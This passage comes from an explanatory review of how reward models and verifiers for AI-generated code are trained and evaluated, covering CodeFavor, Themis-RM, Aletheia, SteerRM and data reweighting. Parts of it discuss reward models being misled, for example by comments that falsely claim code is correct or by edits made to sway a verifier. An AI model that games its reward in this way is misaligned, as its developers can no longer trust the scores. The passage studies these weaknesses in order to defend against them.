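Shum and colleagues trained a coding agent using a reward with the same ceiling. A successful attempt earned 1 plus a learned score between 0 and 1, a failed attempt earned only the learned score, and an unfinished attempt earned the learned score minus 0.5. The agent then solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when it trained on tests alone. That difference is only 15 tasks out of 500, but the combined reward also beat tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks.

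The learned score alone did about as well as the tests alone on those four. It led to faster progress early in training, when few attempts succeed, but weaker results later, probably because of its errors. This experiment supports using learned scores to help improve correctness. It provides little evidence about readability, because the reward model had learned to predict test results too.

Adding another score to test results doesn't always help. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained policies on 12,000 coding problems, using a language model to grade answers against a rubric, or written list of criteria. On two of four benchmarks, training with grades for whole answers did not beat training on tests alone. Grading the individual steps of an answer worked somewhat better.

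Labs' technical reports describe several ways of dividing evaluation between tests and models. In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), an agent gets the full score only if it fixes the fault and every test that passed before still passes. Failed attempts earn some credit for progress, such as the share of tests passed, and inefficient or abnormal behaviour lowers the score even if the attempt succeeds. The developers also use a model to evaluate the attempts.

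Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes additional rewards for coding style and communication in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company also penalises habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The developers added some rewards during training after noticing new behaviour, such as the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, which a test would not penalise. The report doesn't give the weights of these rewards or measure how much each one helped.

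Combining a learned reward with tests carries a less obvious risk. GRPO normally divides each attempt's distance from the group's average reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts pass the tests, and four have a style score of 0.50 and four have 0.52. Each score is 0.01 from the average and the standard deviation is also 0.01, so the results are +1 and −1. The results would be the same if four attempts had passed and four had failed, with rewards of 1 and 0. A trivial difference in style would then affect training as much as the difference between working and broken code. Cursor avoids this by leaving out the division.

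According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), tests or simple rules are enough for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek has stopped using scalar reward models. Instead, the policy grades answers against rubrics and is trained with reinforcement learning to grade better. DeepSeek says this method needs few human annotations and makes the scores very robust. Zhang's experiment gives some reason for doubt, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro was poor at recognising its own wrong programs. But Zhang used short problems and no rubrics, so the same weakness may not appear in DeepSeek's training.

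## What makes a code reward model more accurate and harder to mislead?

A developer who lacks good tests, or who cares about qualities that tests miss, needs an accurate reward model. Showing an LLM judge the results of running a program usually helps, as it did with the BigCodeArena votes, but the program has to run. Other methods need only the text of the code.

### Making pairs without raters

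Three developers' judgments of one pair cost about $6, which is too expensive for hundreds of thousands of pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore trained CodeFavor, their pairwise model, on pairs that no person had compared. Their Commit-Instruct method gives the code before and after a commit to Llama 3 70B, a general language model, which works in three steps:

1. It explains what the change did.
2. It discards the commit if the change was trivial or unclear.
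3. It rewrites both versions to bring out the difference, makes up a request that either could answer, and names the quality that improved.

If a programmer had replaced Program B with Program A, the method would produce a request to remove duplicates, the two functions, and correctness as the criterion. It turned 22,469 Python commits into 20,641 pairs.

The other method, Critic-Evol, starts from a weaker model's code. Llama 3 8B attempted 50,661 programming tasks, and the 70B model reviewed each attempt. It judged 17.9% of the attempts good enough, and those produced no preference pair. For the rest, it identified the fault and wrote a revised program, which became the preferred answer. Nobody ran either program, so if a revision broke working code, the broken version was still labelled as better.

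The reviewer has to be strong. When the 8B model reviewed its own attempts, it approved 27.2% of them. A Mistral Nemo model trained on the resulting pairs averaged 68.2% on correctness, efficiency and security, up from 68.0% before training. When the 70B model was the reviewer, the trained model averaged 75.3%.

Liu and colleagues trained four small language models on each kind of pair. They built each in two forms, one that outputs only a letter and one that writes a critique before choosing. Averaging their published results gives:

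| Training pairs | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Developers' own preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 70.8% | 76.1% | 61.8% |
| From commits | 51.7% | 74.0% | 91.2% | 64.5% |
| From revised code | 58.6% | 72.2% | 92.9% | 62.1% |

Training on revised code improved the models' judgment of correctness more than training on commits, which barely helped. Even 58.6% is poor compared with the 84.9% that developers reached in the same study. The security gain is also less impressive than it looks, because one of the four models, Gemma 2 9B, rated about 95% of the security pairs as ties before training. Most of its improvement came from learning to choose at all.

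Using both kinds of pair worked best overall. The strongest combined model averaged 77.7% on the three qualities, slightly above the 76.1% scored by Llama 3 70B, the much larger model that generated its training data. The version of CodeFavor that outputs only a letter costs about a thirty-fourth as much to run as Llama 3 70B.

The results for agreement with developers, in the last column of the table, are less encouraging. After training on revised code, Mistral Nemo's agreement fell from 66.2% to 62.1% in one form and 61.4% in the other. Across all four models and both forms, agreement fell in four cases, stayed the same in one and rose in three. This test has only 145 pairs, so Mistral Nemo's drop amounts to six or seven pairs, and each percentage has a margin of about 8 points either way. This is weak evidence that training on revised code reduced agreement, but there is also no sign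 that the gains in correctness and security made the models better at predicting what developers like.

### Telling the model which quality to score

Both of Liu and colleagues' methods specify a criterion for each pair of code samples, and CodeFavor uses that criterion to judge the pair. When the team left the criterion blank at test time, accuracy on security fell from 95.2% to 82.6% for Mistral Nemo and from 91.8% to 73.9% for Mistral 7B. Giving the models a general instruction to consider code quality instead avoided most of the loss.

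Paul and colleagues applied the same idea to scalar reward models on a much larger scale. They trained Themis-RM from the Qwen3 language models in two stages, first on more than 110,000 pairs about general helpfulness, harmlessness and relevance, then on more than 350,000 pairs of programs. Of the code pairs, 126,586 came from commits, through the same mining process that produced much of Themis-CodeRewardBench. Another 77,153 came from a code-search dataset, with the relevant program preferred over a similar-looking one that didn't fit the request. In about 55,000 more, a language model had put a bug into the rejected program.

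During training, 65% of the examples came with a prompt for a single criterion, 20% with a prompt listing all the criteria, and 15% with no criterion prompt. Under the readability prompt, for example, the model should favour descriptive names, consistent formatting, modular code, and comments "where necessary". The same program can therefore get a high score for correctness and a low one for readability.

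The loss has three terms:

loss = −ln P(preferred program wins) − λ × ln P(text of the preferred program) + μ × (sum of the two scores)²

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, as in other scalar reward models.

The second term is the ordinary training loss of a language model, which measures how well the network still predicts the preferred program token by token. Training a network only to output scores can make it lose what it learned about code, and this term helps prevent that. The weight λ is 0.4 in the first stage and 0.25 in the second.

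The third term is the penalty from *Helping or Herding?*, which keeps scores close to zero. The published formula gives it the opposite sign, which would reward very large scores, but the text describes the term as restraining them. Its weight, μ, needs to be small. When Paul and colleagues raised it to 0.1 or 0.5, the scores bunched together and accuracy fell, particularly for ranking long lists of programs.

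*CodePMP* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already combined the first two terms. It used them to pretrain reward models on millions of programs, marking a 6.7-billion-parameter model's code as preferred over a 1.3-billion-parameter model's, and then adapted the reward models to mathematics. On the MATH benchmark, choosing the best of 32 answers gave 34.4% accuracy after pretraining with the ranking loss alone and 41.8% with both losses. The difference was less than one percentage point on easier maths problems, and the paper did not test whether the reward models could judge code.

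Paul and colleagues removed parts of their own method from the 8-billion-parameter Themis-RM to see what each contributed:

| Version | All pairs | Correctness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 89.8% | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| No criterion prompts | 87.9% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| Bradley–Terry loss only | 87.2% | 89.4% | 82.6% |
| Bradley–Terry loss only, no first stage | 85.1% | 86.4% | 80.6% |
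| Trained on correctness pairs only | 78.6% | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Trained on readability pairs only | 72.0% | 76.6% | 71.1% |

Criterion prompts add about 2 points, the two extra loss terms together add 2.6, and the first stage adds another 2.1. The experiment removed both loss terms at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

The choice of training pairs matters far more than the extra terms or the first stage. Without either, Themis-RM still beats the general Skywork model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scores 80.0%, by 5 points. Part of that lead comes from training on the same kind of commits that the benchmark contains. The variety of the pairs matters more than their number. A version trained on 50,000 pairs across all eight languages scores 85.3%, while one trained on 50,000 Python pairs scores 78.6%.

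Surprisingly, a model trained only on readability scored 71.1% on readability, 15 points below the full model and below the general Skywork model's 75.1%. Paul and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to judge one quality helps with the others, since a commit that tidies code often fixes something too. The readability-only model presumably also had far fewer training pairs, which could explain much of the gap.

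Combining the weights of five models, each trained on one quality, did not work either, and the merged model scored 77.1%. The team suspects that the models had learned scores on different scales, which the Bradley–Terry loss allows. CodeFavor's developers had more success with averaging weights, perhaps because their models choose between two letters instead of assigning scores.

These changes did less to make the model harder to mislead. On the altered programs in Aletheia-Adv, the 8-billion-parameter Themis-RM scored 72% to 75%, the same as the CodeScaler model of that size, which was trained only on correctness and used no criterion prompts. The higher accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version therefore seems to come mostly from its size.

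Criterion prompts also take more work to use. A developer who wants scores for correctness, security and readability has to run the model three times on every program and then decide how much each score should count.

### Letting the model reason first

A model that writes out its reasoning can work through an example input before judging a program, whereas a scalar reward model scores the program in one pass. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studied how to train reasoning models, which it calls verifiers, to pick out correct code. Each verifier is given a programming-contest problem and two to five candidate programs, exactly one of which passes every test. It reasons in writing and then names a candidate.

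They trained the verifiers with GRPO, with 1 point for a right choice, 0 for a wrong one, and a one-point penalty for an answer in the wrong format. The training set had 50,000 lists of programs, in which the wrong programs passed at most half of their tests. They then tested the verifiers on lists from new problems, on the same lists with edits that made the right program look worse or a wrong one look better, and on near misses, in which the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. Guessing would score about 32%.

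| Verifier | Longest reasoning allowed (tokens) | New problems | Same lists, edited | Near misses | Training cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 4,096 | 42.7% | 31.2% | 36.3% | $1.21 |
| 1.5B | 16,384 | 49.6% | 41.0% | 40.7% | $7.81 |
| 7B | 4,096 | 59.5% | 44.0% | 46.7% | $3.56 |
| 7B | 16,384 | 74.8% | 65.0% | 53.1% | $15.10 |
| 14B | 4,096 | 73.2% | 58.1% | 54.6% | $8.56 |
| 14B | 16,384 | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | $36.99 |

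Longer reasoning made the largest verifier more accurate and much harder to mislead. The edits lowered its score by 15 points with the short reasoning limit and by only 4 with the long one. Since the lists were the same apart from the edits, these drops are a fairly direct measure of how much the edits swayed it. A model that has traced what each program does probably relies less on comments about the program's quality.

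Short reasoning gave no such protection. Among the 7B verifiers, the one with the 4,096-token limit lost 15.5 points to the edits, while one built on a model that does not usually reason at length lost 5.5.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also looked for cheaper alternatives to GRPO, which is expensive because the verifier has to keep generating new verdicts as it learns. Training the 14B verifier on a fixed set of right and wrong verdicts cost $7.09 per step, about a fifth as much as GRPO. Its average accuracy across all the tests was 73.9%, compared with 80.5% with GRPO, and it did equally well on near misses. The 1.5B verifier could not learn this way and gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. Training only on right verdicts lowered accuracy by about 12.6 points at every verifier size.

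In a more practical test, 21 verifiers each chose one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Random choices would have solved 15.6% of the problems and perfect choices 26.2%. The best verifier's choices solved 24.8%, which is 87% of the possible gain over random choice.

This seems to contradict Paul and colleagues, who found that generative models score code poorly. In their tests, R3-Qwen3-14B, which reasons before giving a score, ranked only 45.4% of pairs correctly. Nvidia's 32-billion-parameter generative model ranked 71.7% correctly, still well below the 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model.

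The two studies used different tasks. Paul and colleagues' models scored each program separately, and coarse written scores often produce ties, which count as mistakes. Aletheia's verifiers saw the candidates together and only had to choose one, so they didn't need a scale. Reasoning therefore seems most useful for comparing programs, and scalar scores for rating many programs one at a time.

Aletheia's approach is hard to extend beyond correctness. Its reward depends on knowing which program is right, which Aletheia determined with tests, and no equivalent check exists for whether a function is pleasant to read. One of its findings on contest code also did not fully carry over to Themis-CodeRewardBench, which includes commits and covers qualities other than correctness. On that benchmark, the larger verifiers no longer gained more than the smaller ones from reasoning beyond about 8,000 tokens.

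Using a reasoning verifier is also slow, because ranking five programs in full takes ten comparisons, each with up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning.

### Removing the preference for presentation

Another approach is to find and remove whatever makes a reward model favour well-presented answers. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this without retraining the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and looked for features that were reliably stronger in the Markdown version. They set the ten clearest of these features to zero when the reward model scores an answer.

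This raised the accuracy of six reward models by an average of 7.3 points on the RM-Bench comparisons where style favours the wrong answer. The figure combines results for chat, maths, safety and code.

In September 2026, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, went back to the training data. They first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 general preference pairs, then estimated how each pair had contributed to its bias. To do this, they made many slightly altered copies of the trained model and recorded each copy's loss on every training pair and on groups of RM-Bench comparisons. The result for one pair and one group is called a susceptibility:

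susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the group, loss on the pair − average training loss)

Suppose one copy has a loss of 0.2 on a training pair and 0.5 on the comparisons in which style favours the wrong answer, and another copy has losses of 0.6 and 0.9. If both copies have the same average training loss, the covariance is 0.04 and the susceptibility is −0.04. The copy that does better on the training pair also does better on those comparisons, so giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on them.

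The researchers then aimed for lower loss when style favours the wrong answer, and accepted higher loss when style favours the right one. They used a matrix calculation to find the smallest overall change in the pairs' weights that should produce this shift, then retrained the model with the new weights. The weight was negative for 5.3% of the pairs, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

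| RM-Bench accuracy | Style favours the right answer | Same style | Style favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, before | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Overall, after | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Chat, before | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Chat, after | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Code, before | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Code, after | 73.2% | 52.9% | 29.4% |

The method removed almost all of the style bias in chat but none in code. Its 0.3-point gain on code has a standard error of 1.3 points. A more detailed target, which emphasized code more than any other area, raised the code score by 2.1 points with a standard error of 2.2, so both gains may be due to chance. The more detailed target also swapped the labels of 18.1% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test set, by 4.3 points.

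The equations for the invented comments example give this model a weight of about 0.05 on correctness in code and 0.94 on style. Removing the style bias completely would have brought all three code figures to around 52%, because the model can hardly distinguish right code from wrong. It would have been fairer to plain answers but no better at finding bugs. One likely reason the bias survived is that reweighting can only strengthen patterns already in the data, and a general collection may have few pairs in which plain, correct code is preferred to elaborate, wrong code.

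The method also requires a lot of compute. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, before any retraining. The weights can be reused on models of the same family, but they helped a Llama model much less. SteerRM needs far less compute, but its average gain may likewise include a weak result on code.

Comments are much simpler to deal with, because they can be deleted before the reward model reads the program, as Liu and colleagues did with CodeFavor's revised code. Deleting them takes almost no computation and prevents a false claim above Program B from raising its score.

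A reward model that scores code with the comments removed can't distinguish a helpful comment from a misleading one. A policy trained against its score gets no credit for explaining an unusual step and no penalty for writing a comment above every line, so its commenting habits will mostly stay as they were. If a user asks for documentation inside the code, the score will ignore that part of the request. Deleting comments also leaves other surface features in place, such as variable names and the explanation around the code.

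A developer who prompts the reward model to score each criterion separately could delete comments before scoring correctness and keep them when scoring readability. Comments claiming that the code is correct then couldn't raise the correctness score, but useful comments would still count toward readability.

### Do better scores match what developers prefer?

The revised-code pairs raised CodeFavor's average accuracy on correctness, efficiency and security from 65.8% to 74.6%, but its agreement with developers rose only from 61.8% to 62.1%. General language models show a similar mismatch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 81.2% on the three qualities and matched developers' choices 64.8% of the time, while Mistral Nemo without CodeFavor's training averaged 68.0% and matched them 66.2% of the time.

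This is partly to be expected, because better judgment of correctness helps predict a preference only when one of the programs is wrong. If that were true of a fifth of the pairs, and developers always picked the working program, CodeFavor's 8-point gain on correctness would raise its agreement with developers by about 1.6 points. That is two or three pairs out of 145, far too few to detect in this test.

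When two programs both work, developers choose between them for other reasons, which the training data may not reflect. The revised programs in CodeFavor's training set had no comments, but comments were not removed from the programs in the test of developers' preferences, so a model trained on that set had little chance to learn how much developers like or dislike them. Models trained on pairs from commits did slightly better on that test, perhaps because commits contain changes that programmers chose to make.

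Themis-RM's much larger training collection has the same gap. Of its roughly 460,000 pairs, about 8,500 come from the LMArena votes and HelpSteer3-Preference, where people compared two answers directly. About 12,000 more come from Stack Exchange votes, and another general collection adds a few. Paul and colleagues took the general and science questions from HelpSteer3-Preference but left out the code comparisons. They did not test Themis-RM on people's votes about code, so its readability score of 86% to 88% measures agreement with merged commits, which might not be what a user would pick.

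Training on human choices alone has the opposite problem. Nvidia's model trained only on people's code comparisons scored close to chance on one test of correctness. A criterion prompt could in principle keep human preference separate from correctness. Human comparisons would become a sixth quality, "what developers chose", alongside the five that Themis-RM already scores. Paul and colleagues' results suggest that adding a quality need not harm the others, but they did not test this one.
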